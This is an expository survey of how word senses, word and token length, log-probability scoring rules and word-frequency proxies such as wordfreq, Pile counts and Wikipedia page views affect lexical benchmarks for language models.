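WordNet often makes very fine distinctions between senses. It separates *building* as a structure, as the act of constructing something, as a commercial activity and as the people inside. One of its entries belongs to 75 synsets. WordNet also counts unrelated meanings, such as the two of *bank*, in the same way as related ones, such as *honey* for the food and for a loved one. Unrelated meanings may be easier for a model to tell apart, but a word with unrelated meanings could have the same sense count as a word with related ones.

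*SemBench* (Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct measure of difficulty, the similarity between competing senses. A model reads a definition of one sense of a word, writes a sentence using the word in that sense, and then defines the word again from its own sentence. A separate program checks whether the new definition is closer to the original or to the definition of another sense. The researchers make items harder by choosing a very similar sense for this comparison, and easier by choosing a very different one. A word with two nearly identical senses can therefore be harder than one with ten distinct senses.

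Another option is to have a model sort sentences by what a word means in each, without a dictionary. This task is called word sense induction. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) tested it with models including Llama 3.3 70B. As its title indicates, the results are not yet good enough to replace dictionaries.

### Choosing the right sense in a sentence

Word sense disambiguation tests individual senses directly. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) compared many models on this task, using WordNet's definitions as the options. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, scored 82.3% on the main test set and 76.8% on sentences from 42 different subject areas.

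GPT-4o scored 45.6% on a subset of items that every specialised disambiguation system in an earlier study had got wrong. The subset may therefore include many rare senses, but it wasn't selected for them. Meconi and colleagues conclude that models still struggle with uncommon senses. However, their main results divide items by difficulty and subject, not by how common the sense is, so they don't show how large the accuracy gap between rare and dominant senses is.

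When the researchers shuffled the definitions, average accuracy fell, most of all for the smallest model, which tended to choose options near the top of the list. This is indirect evidence that the number of senses is not the only source of difficulty, because WordNet generally lists a word's most common sense first. A model with this habit would do well on the most common senses without understanding the sentence, and badly on rare ones.

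When GPT-4o picks the wrong sense of a word, it doesn't always pick a more common one. In a sentence about a stranger who "started to cross the street", it chose the definition of *start* as jumping in surprise, which is much rarer than the correct meaning. For "five men and women", it chose the sense of *man* as any human being.

Many of its other errors were far less clear-cut. On 400 items, GPT-4o got 330 right, or 82.5%, and an expert human annotator got 365, or 91.25%. A second expert judged that 45 of the model's 70 errors were borderline cases, mainly because WordNet's senses are so close together. The same was true of 33 of the human's 35 errors. If borderline answers count as correct for both, GPT-4o scores 93.75% and the human 99.5%. (The paper gives an adjusted figure of 88.75% for GPT-4o, but it seems to have added the 25 serious errors to the correct answers instead of the 45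 borderline ones.)

GPT-4o did better still when it explained a word's meaning in its own words. An expert judged 96% of its explanations on the main test set to be good. The two results are not directly comparable, because an explanation can be correct without distinguishing between two similar dictionary senses. However, much of the apparent difficulty of polysemous words in this test comes from having to choose between WordNet's definitions.

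Newer models have improved on the main task. Philippov and colleagues measured 95.6% in 2026, 13 points above GPT-4o's score, although their corrected answer key may account for some of the difference. *Inspicio* (2026), a study of word senses in historical languages, reviews earlier work and concludes that even the strongest systems still make mistakes on rare senses and on senses that depend on subtle features of the context.

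## What does the length of an item measure?

A longer item can be easier or harder for a model, depending on which part is long. A longer description usually gives the model more clues, while a longer target word tends to be rarer and offers more chances to make a mistake. For answer options, the effect depends largely on how the tester scores them, because adding up log-probabilities favours short answers and averaging them favours long ones.

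| Length of | Expected effect on accuracy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Description, in words | Higher | More clues rule out more wrong words |
| Target word, in letters | Lower | Long words tend to be rare, and spelling tasks involve more steps |
| Target word, in tokens | Lower | The model has to get every token right |
| Answer options, in tokens | Either | It depends on the scoring rule and on whether the right answer is the longer one |

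### Longer descriptions

Accuracy rose slightly with description length in the WordNet test (ρ = 0.12), possibly because longer descriptions contain more clues. Xu and colleagues imagine a friend who glimpsed an animal with "some sharp spikes" on a hike. It could have been a hedgehog or a porcupine, and a few more words about the length of the spikes might settle it.

But a specific concept also tends to take more words to define than a general one, and lexicographers put more care into some entries than others. Specific concepts may also have rarer names, in which case the correlation between length and accuracy would understate how much the extra words help.

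To separate these explanations, a tester could describe *crepe* in three ways:

- "a small very thin pancake" (5 words)
- "a pancake" (2 words)
- "a pancake that is small and also happens to be very thin" (12 words)

If only clues matter, the model should do worst with the two-word version and about equally well with the five-word and twelve-word versions. If it does better with twelve words than with five, length helps even without new information.

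The tester could also cut every WordNet definition to five words. The longest definitions would lose the most clues. If models still scored higher on the words that originally had long definitions, the cause would have to be the words themselves or the way lexicographers had described them. The tester could then distinguish between these two causes by having other people write new descriptions of the same words, all equally long.

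### Short words tend to be common

Common words tend to be short, a pattern linguists call the brevity law or the law of abbreviation. Zipf explained it by economy of effort, since people save the most by shortening the words they use most often. Casas and colleagues calculated rank correlations between frequency and number of letters for words that adults used in conversations with children:

| Language | ρ with frequency in Wikipedia | ρ with frequency in conversation |
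|---|---|---|
| English | −0.200 | −0.324 |
| Dutch | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Spanish | −0.167 | −0.362 |

A list of long words will usually contain more rare words than a list of short ones, but the correlation between length and frequency is too weak to produce a large length effect by itself. Suppose that frequency has a correlation of 0.14 with accuracy, as in the WordNet test, and −0.2 with word length. If length has no effect of its own, its correlation with accuracy should be about 0.14 × −0.2, or −0.03. A much stronger correlation would need another explanation.

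### Counting letters

When language models count the letters in a word, the word's length matters much more than its frequency. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) picked 10,000 words at random from a list of about 333,000. They asked eight models how many times each letter occurred in each word. GPT-4o did best, making errors in 17% of words, while most of the models made errors in more than half.

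The researchers then correlated errors with several properties of the words. A positive correlation means that errors were more common for words with higher values of that property.

| Property of the word | ρ with errors, eight models | ρ with errors, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | −0.05 to 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.15 to −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.19 |
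| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Number of letters minus number of different letters | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.50 |

Word frequency made practically no difference to accuracy. The best predictor was the number of letters in a word minus the number of different letters, which measures repetition. *Unbelievable*, for example, has 12 letters but only 8 different ones, so it scores 4. The models could usually tell which letters were in a word but often miscounted those that appeared more than once.

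Repetition also explains why most models made more errors on common letters than on rare ones. Common letters are more likely to occur several times in a word. Someone who looked only at letter frequency might have wrongly concluded that familiarity makes letters harder to count.

Some of the length effect comes from the scoring, which counted a word as wrong if the model miscounted any of its letters. If a model counted each different letter correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get 81% of words with four different letters right but only 60% of words with ten.

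*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) avoided this problem by asking one question at a time. It used four tasks and 175,000 strings, balanced across lengths of 4 to 10 characters. The table gives averages for seven models. The correlations (Pearson's r) are with correct answers, so a negative value now means that the property made the task harder.

| Task | Accuracy | r with word length | r with number of tokens |
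|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 77.3% | −0.209 | −0.048 |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | −0.383 | −0.143 |
| Find a letter's first position | 43.6% | −0.185 | 0.000 |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4% | −0.185 | −0.039 |

Longer words were harder in every task, though the correlations were mostly weaker than in the earlier study. Weaker correlations would be expected without the all-or-nothing scoring, but the narrower range of lengths may also have contributed. Length had the strongest effect when the model had to count the different letters, which requires processing the whole word.

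Word length is partly a proxy for how many times a letter repeats and how late in the word it appears, since longer words have room for more of both. Models did worse when the count was higher (r = −0.307 for counting one letter).

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date. The comparison between properties is still useful because it shows that a length effect is not necessarily caused by word frequency.

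### Comparing lengths at similar frequencies

*SetLexSem Challenge* (Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen, 2024) tested length and frequency with a task that doesn't depend on what the words mean. A model received two sets of words or numbers and had to combine them, for example by listing the members that appear in both. Its accuracy should be the same whichever words are in the sets.

To separate length from frequency, the researchers ranked English words by how often they occur in Google Books and divided the ranking into ten bands. They then compared sets of three-letter words with sets of five-letter words from the same band. They ran this part only on Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

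Average accuracy was higher for five-letter words in all eight bands where a comparison was possible. The difference ranged from 1.7 to 16.6 percentage points, although it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes went the other way. The brevity law can't explain this result, because words in the same band have similar frequencies and any remaining difference in frequency would tend to favour the shorter words.

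The experiment provides less evidence about frequency, because the paper reports the accuracy gap between the two lengths in each frequency band but not whether accuracy on words of one length rises or falls from band to band.

Claude Haiku's results for words and numbers of one to four characters went in opposite directions:

| Characters | Accuracy, words | Accuracy, numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 93.5% |
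| 2 | 91.6% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 73.2% |

The trend for numbers may have little to do with how well models read long numbers. There are only ten single-digit numbers, so two sets of them often overlap, while two sets of four-digit numbers hardly ever do. In the paper's breakdown of errors for numbers, the model found the common members about 99% of the time when there were any, but correctly gave an empty set only about 60% of the time when there were none. Longer numbers would therefore make the task harder even if the model read them perfectly, because more pairs of sets would have no common members.

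The amount of material in an item affected accuracy more than word length did. Across the study's seven models, accuracy fell from 90.4% for sets with 2 members to 54.4% for sets with 16.

### Target words with several tokens

The number of tokens in a word depends on the word's frequency as well as its length, because tokenizers give common strings of letters their own tokens. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an older OpenAI tokenizer splits the 20 characters of "The sun is brilliant" into 4 tokens and the 19 characters of the Spanish "El sol es brillante" into 5.

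When a model writes a word, each additional token is another chance to make a mistake. If it has a 90% chance of getting each token right, it will write a one-token word correctly 90% of the time but a three-token word only 73% of the time. In one of the set tasks, the model had to copy the unusual word *schoolmaam* but listed *schoolma* and *am* as two separate words.

This simple calculation probably overstates the problem, because later tokens are often easy to predict. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits *strawberry* into *st*, *raw* and *berry*, and once a model has written the first two tokens, there are few other ways to continue. The model is most likely to go wrong at the first token, where a more common word may be more probable.

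Splitting a word into several tokens can also help. When Uzan and Pinter asked GPT-4o for the position of a letter, it did worse the longer the token containing that letter was (r = −0.245 for first positions and −0.259 for last positions). A long token apparently makes it harder for the model to tell where each letter is. A word in several short tokens could therefore be easier for this task than one in a single long token, even though it would be harder to produce from a definition.

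To measure the effect of token count alone, a tester would need to compare words with the same frequency and number of letters. FreqBLiMP instead matches its sentences on token length.

### How the scoring rule creates a length effect

Many multiple-choice tests are scored like minimal pairs. The tester scores each option from its token probabilities and treats the highest-scoring one as the model's choice.

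Suppose one answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, and another has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. The probability of the whole answer is 0.3² = 0.09 for the short one and 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078 for the long one. The natural log of each token's probability is −1.20 in the short answer and −0.51 in the long one.

| Scoring rule | Two-token answer | Five-token answer | Model's "choice" |
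|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −2.41 | −2.55 | Two tokens |
| Average per token | −1.20 | −0.51 | Five tokens |
| Sum ÷ ((5 + number of tokens) ÷ 6)^0.8 | −2.13 | −1.70 | Five tokens |

The last rule is a compromise, and *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) lists it as one of three common ways to score sentences. It penalises length less than a sum does, and it picks the longer answer here.

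The model's probabilities are the same in every row. If the two-token answer is correct, the model gets the item right under the first rule and wrong under the other two. Accuracy will therefore be higher with sums than with averages on a benchmark whose correct answers tend to be shorter than its wrong ones.

Dividing by the number of characters is another common option, but its result depends on spelling. If the two-token answer has 10 characters and the five-token answer has 20, the five-token answer scores higher (−0.13 against −0.24). If the two-token answer has 20 characters and the five-token answer has 15, the two-token answer scores higher (−0.12 against −0.17).

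### Why averaging doesn't solve the problem

*LBR* (2026), a study of systems that recommend products by generating their names, points out that averaging log-probabilities over tokens treats every token as equally informative. Tokens that are almost certain once the model has started a word add almost nothing to the total but still increase the token count, so they pull the average towards zero.

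For example, suppose a model gives *plum*, a single token, a probability of 0.3. It gives the first token of *strawberry* a probability of 0.1 and the next two 0.99 each. *Plum* is about three times as probable, and its summed log-probability is higher (−1.20 against −2.32). But the average per token for *strawberry* is −0.77, so the less probable word scores higher when log-probabilities are averaged.

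*Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) scores each option by subtracting the log-probability it has after a neutral prompt, which measures how much the question raises the option's probability. In one of the paper's tests, the option "moves" has one token and "stays still" has three, so a sum of token log-probabilities would favour "moves". The paper also rejects averages, because they would replace the bias towards short options with one towards predictable options. The three scoring rules it compares chose the same option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time.

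Minimal pairs have the same problem when the two sentences differ in length. In *Under the Influence* (2026), *himself* has two tokens and other reflexive pronouns have one, which distorts comparisons based on sums. Averages were misleading for words such as *ever*, which need a negative or similar word earlier in the sentence. That word made the grammatical sentence longer, so a model trained without examples of this construction wrongly appeared to have learned it.

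No length correction works best in every case. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing by characters often gave higher accuracy than averaging over tokens on PIQA and HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, but not for every training method. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested corrections on models that read both images and text. Accuracy rose on questions where the shorter option was right and fell where the longer one was right, so the average gain was small or negative.

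An alternative is to list the options as A, B, C and D and compare only the probabilities of the letters, so that all the scored answers have the same length. But small models often can't use this format.

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared these choices on 26 models with 2 billion parameters each. They looked for scores that rose steadily during training, stood clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. Scoring the full answers beat the alternatives in 76% of comparisons, and using letters did in 20%. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%.

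Dividing by characters had only a small advantage over other ways of handling length: it did better in 55% of comparisons for the smaller models. These tests measure how useful a score is for tracking training, not whether it measures the intended ability.

The choice of method can still change which model looks best. Two reasonable set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders (Kendall's tau = −0.6). The set-ups differed in several ways, including whether they adjusted for length, so the reversal can't be attributed to the length adjustment alone.

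### Correcting for length and frequency together

Researchers also use log-probabilities to predict how acceptable people will find a sentence. Long sentences and sentences with rare words have low log-probabilities even when people find them perfectly acceptable. A common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (p − u) ÷ number of tokens

Here p is the log-probability the model gives the sentence, and u is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities based on their frequencies alone. SLOR is therefore the average amount by which a token's log-probability in the sentence exceeds its log-probability based on frequency alone.

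Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, questioned whether every model needs the same correction. They added two adjustable numbers, β for frequency and γ for length, and called the result MORCELA:

MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) ÷ number of tokens

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is the same as SLOR. The researchers estimated β and γ from people's ratings of 1,450 English sentences from a linguistics journal, using models from the Pythia and OPT families.

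The best value of γ was positive for every model, which means dividing by length overcorrects. With a γ of 10, for example, a 5-token sentence gains 2 points and a 20-token sentence gains 0.5, which offsets some of the advantage that division gives long sentences.

The best β was always below 1, so SLOR also corrects too much for frequency. Suppose a five-token sentence has p = −20 and u = −45. Replacing a common word with a rare one lowers u by 8, but the context makes the rare word fairly predictable, so p falls by only 4. SLOR then rises from 5.0 to 5.8, as if the rare word had made the sentence more acceptable. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0, the score is 0.5 for both sentences. Too strong a correction can therefore reverse the frequency effect, so that rare words raise the score.

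Larger models generally needed less correction for frequency because they were better at predicting rare words from context. They still needed some, and their best γ was higher, so a fixed formula would treat small and large models differently.

For the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA's correlation with people's ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's and up to 0.33 higher than that of uncorrected log-probabilities. Most of the improvement came from the length adjustment. Changing β alone helped little or not at all, but changing it together with γ improved the fit further for almost every model.

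The exact values may not apply to other languages, newer models or different kinds of sentences. Tjuatja and colleagues recommend estimating the corrections separately for each model. Testers who use minimal pairs can avoid much of the problem by choosing sentences that match in length and word frequency.

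## What can stand in for an unknown training corpus?

Researchers who can't see a model's training text usually measure how common words are in some other text. This seems to work well for common words. In a 2026 comparison, a general frequency list gave almost the same results as counts from the models' own training text. But for little-known people and places, Wikipedia page views were almost unrelated to how often the names occurred in the training text. Researchers can also estimate exposure from a released model, but the estimates are rough, and the published tests don't cover rare dictionary words.

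### The choice in the WordNet test

Most developers don't publish their training text. Xu and colleagues give uncertainty about what the models were trained on as their reason for using *wordfreq*, a general frequency list, in the WordNet test. But two of the six models in that test, Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 6.9B, were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Researchers can also reconstruct the order in which the text was used in training.

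Counting WordNet's words in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, would have given a second correlation for each Pythia model to compare with the 0.148 and 0.136 from *wordfreq*. Close agreement would have been a reason to trust *wordfreq* as a proxy for the other four models. LongTail-Swap needs no proxy because its words come from the training text of the models it tests, but few testers have their models' training text.

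### How wordfreq works

Robyn Speer's *wordfreq* is a free program that looks up word frequencies in over 40 languages. For English, it combines seven kinds of text: Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. For each word, it drops the highest and lowest of the seven frequencies and averages the rest. It then rescales the averages so that they add up to 1 across all words.

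Suppose a botanical term occurs 12 times per million words in Wikipedia and 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 times per million in the other six sources. The average is 3 per million, or 1.8 without the highest and lowest values. Dropping those values is a sensible way to limit the effect of unusual sources, but it understates the term's frequency in a training corpus that contains a lot of Wikipedia.

Rare words are a bigger problem for a test on all of WordNet. The full English list in *wordfreq* stops at one occurrence per 100 million words, a Zipf value of 1, and any word not on it gets a 0. The gap between 1 and 0 doesn't affect ρ, which depends only on order, but all the unlisted words tie. In a training corpus of a trillion words, one unlisted word might occur 5,000 times and another 100 times, yet both would get a 0.

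Phrases can have the opposite problem, an estimated frequency that is too high. WordNet contains many entries of more than one word, such as *fountain pen*, and *wordfreq* estimates their frequency from the separate words, assuming that the words often appear together. If each of two words occurs 100 times per million, the estimate for the pair is 50 per million, even if the pair itself hardly ever occurs. Speer gives the example of *owl-flavored*, which gets a Zipf value of 3.3, or about two per million, higher than the value for *dumpling* in British subtitles. Xu and colleagues don't describe how they handled phrases, so some obscure WordNet entries may have counted as fairly common.

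The program stores word frequencies with a precision of 1%, but Speer writes that it is unclear how anyone would measure their accuracy.

### Why wordfreq stopped

The wordfreq data describe language up to about 2021, and Speer announced in *wordfreq/SUNSET.md* (2024) that there would be no more updates. The blog jmason.ie quoted the announcement on 19 September 2024. Speer gives several reasons in a longer version, which Tesio reposted as *Why wordfreq will not be updated*.

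Robyn Speer stopped updating the word-frequency dataset wordfreq partly because the web now contains so much AI-generated text that counts from it no longer reflect how people write. For example, ChatGPT used *delve* so much that the word became about ten times as common overall. Data also became harder to get after Twitter (now X) closed its raw data feed and Reddit began to charge high prices for its archives. Speer also did not want to work on anything that could benefit generative AI or that people could mistake for it.

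How often people use a word used to roughly match how often it appeared in a model's training data, but AI-generated text has weakened that match. The training data of a model trained on recent web pages may contain *delve* ten times as often as *wordfreq* implies, a difference of one point on the Zipf scale. Removing AI-generated text from a frequency list would make it a better record of human language but a worse proxy for that model's exposure.

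This hardly affects the WordNet test, because its six models were trained mostly on text written before the change. It matters more for the models of 2026, and so do words that have entered the language since 2021.

### What proxy error does to a correlation

Suppose a proxy equals a model's true exposure plus random error, and the error has nothing to do with whether the model answers correctly. The error makes the proxy more spread out than exposure but doesn't change its covariance with accuracy, so the correlation shrinks:

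observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between proxy and exposure

For example, suppose exposure has a variance of 1 and the proxy's error has a variance of 0.5625. The proxy's variance is then 1.5625 and its standard deviation 1.25, so its correlation with exposure is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. A true correlation of 0.175 between exposure and accuracy would be measured as 0.175 × 0.8 = 0.14 with the proxy, which is the average correlation in the WordNet test.

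The 0.8 is an assumption. The table shows the true correlation that would produce the observed 0.14 with better and worse proxies. The formula is exact for Pearson's r and approximate for ρ.

| Correlation between proxy and exposure | True correlation behind an observed 0.14 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.175 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 |

Correcting for random error in *wordfreq* wouldn't turn a weak correlation into a strong one unless *wordfreq* is a very poor proxy, but such error could explain differences between models. The correlation with *wordfreq* was 0.148 for Pythia 1.4B and 0.121 for Llama 2 13B. If *wordfreq* had a correlation of 0.95 with Pythia's exposure but only 0.8 with Llama's, the true correlations would be 0.156 and 0.151, and the gap would almost disappear.

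Errors that follow a pattern are harder to deal with, because they can raise or lower a correlation. The Pile contains many biomedical papers, and *wordfreq* has no such source, so medical terms look rarer in *wordfreq* than they were in Pythia's training data. If Pythia names them well, it will seem to get many rare words right, and the correlation between frequency and accuracy will be too low.

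Mixing languages can cause even larger errors. For example, a model might be trained on 100 times as much English text as Dutch. It might name 80% of English words and 40% of Dutch words, but do equally well on common and rare words within each language. *wordfreq* gives frequencies within a language, so an English word and a Dutch word with a Zipf value of 4 look equally common, although the English word appeared about 100 times as often in the model's training text.

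A tester picks 100 words from each language, some with a Zipf value of 4 and the rest with a value of 3:

| Words with a Zipf value of 4 | Accuracy at Zipf 4 | Accuracy at Zipf 3 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 English, 20 Dutch | 72% | 48% | 0.24 |
| 20 English, 80 Dutch | 48% | 72% | −0.24 |

Both rows come from the same model, which does better on words that appeared more often in its training data. The sign of ρ depends only on which language more of the common words come from. Calculating ρ separately for each language would help, but more data wouldn't.

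### Word counts and pair counts

Even a perfect count of *takeaway* in the training text would be a poor guide to how often the word refers to a union's concession. A sense count would include only passages that use the word in that sense. A pair count would include only passages where the word appears near terms from its definition, such as *union* and *concession*.

The best evidence that pair counts matter comes from facts rather than definitions. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. They tested how well a single linear formula could replace the model's computation from, say, *Miles Davis* to *trumpet*. They checked the formula by using it to edit the model's internal representation of Miles Davis and seeing whether the answer changed to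 another musician's instrument.

For the OLMo models, the success rate of these edits correlated more strongly with how often the two names occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the first name alone (0.66) or the second alone (0.59). Edits almost always worked once the pairs for a kind of fact occurred together about 1,000 times on average for the 7-billion-parameter model, or 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter one.

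These figures describe how a model stores facts, not how accurately it answers. A model can also answer correctly when two terms rarely occur together. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the star and constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average.

Pair counts are also harder to obtain for definitions. *Miles Davis* and *trumpet* are fixed strings, but a passage can explain *takeaway* in many ways. Searching for WordNet's exact wording would mostly find copies of WordNet, so the count would measure how often the model could have memorised the answer. Searching for a few key words would find more of the useful passages, along with some irrelevant ones. A word count is therefore still the practical choice for most lexical benchmarks, although even an exact count only approximates how often the word's meaning is explained in the corpus.

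### wordfreq against a model's own training text

Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, made a kind of comparison that the WordNet test lacks, though for a different task. They used 15,155 metaphorical words in sentences from British news, fiction, academic writing and conversation. People recruited online had rated how novel each metaphor was. For example, the metaphor in *I must fill the quota* is very conventional, while *pilgrimage* in a travel headline counted as novel.

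Earlier studies had found that novel metaphors tend to have high surprisal. Surprisal is the negative log-probability a model gives a word based on the words before it, so unexpected words have high surprisal. Momen and Zarrieß suspected that word frequency might explain the finding, because rare words are usually less expected too.

The study measured each word's rarity in two ways, from *wordfreq* and from counts in the Pile, and compared both measures with the novelty ratings and with the surprisal of eight Pythia models. In the table, a positive ρ means that rarer words tended to be rated more novel or to have higher surprisal.

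| Compared with | ρ, *wordfreq* | ρ, counts in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Human novelty ratings | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Surprisal, Pythia 70M (smallest) | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Surprisal, Pythia 12B (largest) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Surprisal, Pythia 70M early in training | 0.89 | 0.95 |

*wordfreq* is slightly closer to the human ratings, and the Pile counts are slightly closer to the models' surprisal. Both differences are in the expected direction, since people learn from language in general and Pythia was trained only on the Pile. Neither is large enough to change the conclusions.

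The main finding is that word frequency predicted novelty better than surprisal did at every model size and training stage. Among fully trained models, the correlation between surprisal and novelty fell from 0.45 for the smallest to 0.31 for the largest. It was highest, at 0.62, when the smallest model had been trained on only 268 million of its 300 billion tokens. At that point, its surprisal also had a correlation of 0.95 with word frequency. Momen and Zarrieß therefore warn against concluding that small or barely trained models predict words in a more human way.

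Partial correlations support this point even more strongly. With *wordfreq* held constant, the correlation between surprisal and novelty drops from 0.62 to 0.09 for the barely trained model, from 0.45 to 0.12 for the same model after full training, and from 0.31 to 0.07 for the largest model. Almost all the information about novelty that surprisal seemed to provide was therefore already available from a frequency list.

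Momen and Zarrieß don't report how closely *wordfreq* and the Pile counts agree with each other, but their results set limits. Early in training, surprisal had a ρ of 0.885 with one and 0.953 with the other. Two variables that are both so close to a third can't be far apart, and for these values the correlation between them must be at least

0.885 × 0.953 − √((1 − 0.885²) × (1 − 0.953²)) = 0.70

A more likely figure is 0.885 ÷ 0.953, or about 0.93. This assumes that surprisal at this stage was related to *wordfreq* only through the frequencies in the Pile. With a proxy that good, the WordNet correlation would rise only from 0.14 to 0.15.

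The agreement is probably worse in the WordNet test, because the metaphors came from ordinary text, where common words dominate, and many WordNet words are rare. The metaphor words were easy to rank. Counts from the first 2 million tokens of training had a ρ of 0.626 with the novelty ratings, almost the same as the 0.633 for counts from all 300 billion. A sample of 2 million tokens couldn't rank words that occur once in 100 million.

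### Wikipedia page views

For people, places and things, researchers often use the number of visits to a Wikipedia article as a proxy. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) checked this proxy against the 7.4 trillion tokens of training text for two OLMo models.

The researchers randomly sampled 5,000 each of people, locations, organisations, works of art and products from Wikidata, a public database. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous alternative names, such as *us* for the United States. They then counted how often each remaining name appeared in the training text and kept the 200 rarest and 200 most common items of each type, 2,000 in total.

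They also asked the OLMo models three times per pair which of two items was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking. The table gives the average ρ between each ranking and the counts in the training text.

| Ranking | All 2,000 items | Rarest items | Most common items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Choices by OLMo 7B | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Choices by OLMo 32B | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

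The 0.755 is high in large part because of how the researchers chose the items, so it is weaker support for page views than it appears. With the middle of the range missing, a proxy can score high just by separating famous items from obscure ones. A proxy that separated the two groups perfectly but ranked the items within each at random would still have a ρ of 0.75, because three-quarters of the variation in ranks lies between the two halves of a list.

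Within the groups, the correlation varies by type. Among the rarest items, page views had a ρ of 0.269 for products but practically zero for people and locations. Among the most common, ρ was 0.701 for locations and 0.160 for art. Page views are therefore good enough to divide items into popular and obscure, as many studies of factual recall do, but a poor basis for comparing one obscure item with another.

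Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' popularity judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow page views. They compare every ranking with exposure but don't report the correlation between the models' choices and page views, so their results fit this conclusion without testing it directly. The results suggest that asking a model what is popular can be a better proxy for exposure than page views, at least for rare names. Even then, ρ is only about 0.3, so the proxy has a lot of error.

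For models whose training text is unknown, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* compares page views with the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to a name without context. Across 22 models, ρ averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with real counts, because a name's log-probability also depends on how predictable its later tokens are.

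### Estimating exposure from a released model

A released model contains traces of its training text, and researchers have tried at least three ways to recover word frequencies from them.

One stand-in for word frequency in the corpus is the order of the tokenizer's vocabulary. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Frequent strings therefore enter the vocabulary early and get low numbers. The developers of ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek publish these vocabularies but not their training text.

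Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, found that the relation between a token's number in the vocabulary and its frequency has a similar shape in different languages and kinds of text. They measured this relation in known corpora, fitted several lines to the points on logarithmic scales, and used a weighted average of the lines to estimate frequencies for another tokenizer. They tested the method on SmolLM and Pythia, whose training text is available. The average error was about 5.7% for SmolLM and 4.9% for Pythia, which in most comparisons was no more than about half the error of simpler methods.

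These percentages make the method look more exact than it is. For Pythia, the 4.9% is an error in the logarithm of a token's share of the text. If a token makes up 1 in 100,000 tokens, the base-10 logarithm of its share is −5, and 4.9% of that is about 0.25. The estimated share would be off by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8. That is a quarter of a point on the Zipf scale, which is still accurate enough to sort tokens into broad frequency bands.

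The greater limitation for lexical benchmarks is that the method works only for tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't include most of WordNet's 147,278 strings, and a rare word's frequency can't be inferred from the frequencies of its pieces. The text used to build a tokenizer can also differ from the text used to train the model.

The second method uses the model's internal representations. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how often a name occurred from how well their linear formula worked for facts about it. They built it with OLMo, whose counts they knew, then applied it to GPT-J, an older open model, without using the counts from GPT-J's training text. The estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count in 65% of cases. Estimates based on the model's log-probabilities and accuracy came that close in 42% of cases, and always guessing the average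 did in 31%.

The method worked less well in the other direction, from GPT-J to OLMo. 49% of its estimates were within a factor of ten, compared with 41% for each of the alternatives. Estimates of pair counts were at best moderately better than guessing the average. Some errors were huge. The name of the constellation *Boötes* occurred 2,817 times, but the estimate was 974,550. For *Princess Diana*, with a true count of 27,094, the estimate was 5,826 when the fact was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

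With errors this large, the method can separate very common names from very rare ones but little else. It also needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for their commercial models, and the tests covered only facts.

The third method is to count words in text the model writes, which works even for a closed model. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) asked models to continue pieces of text as stories and counted the words in the results. They added these counts to the frequencies from *wordfreq*, giving extra weight to words that *wordfreq* doesn't list.

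Lu and colleagues used the combined frequencies to choose between different wordings of the same prompt, on the theory that models do better with common words. Translations were better with the correction than without it. With DeepSeek-V3, one quality measure improved for every language it covered. But they do not compare their frequency estimates with true training counts, and better translations don't establish that the estimates are more accurate.

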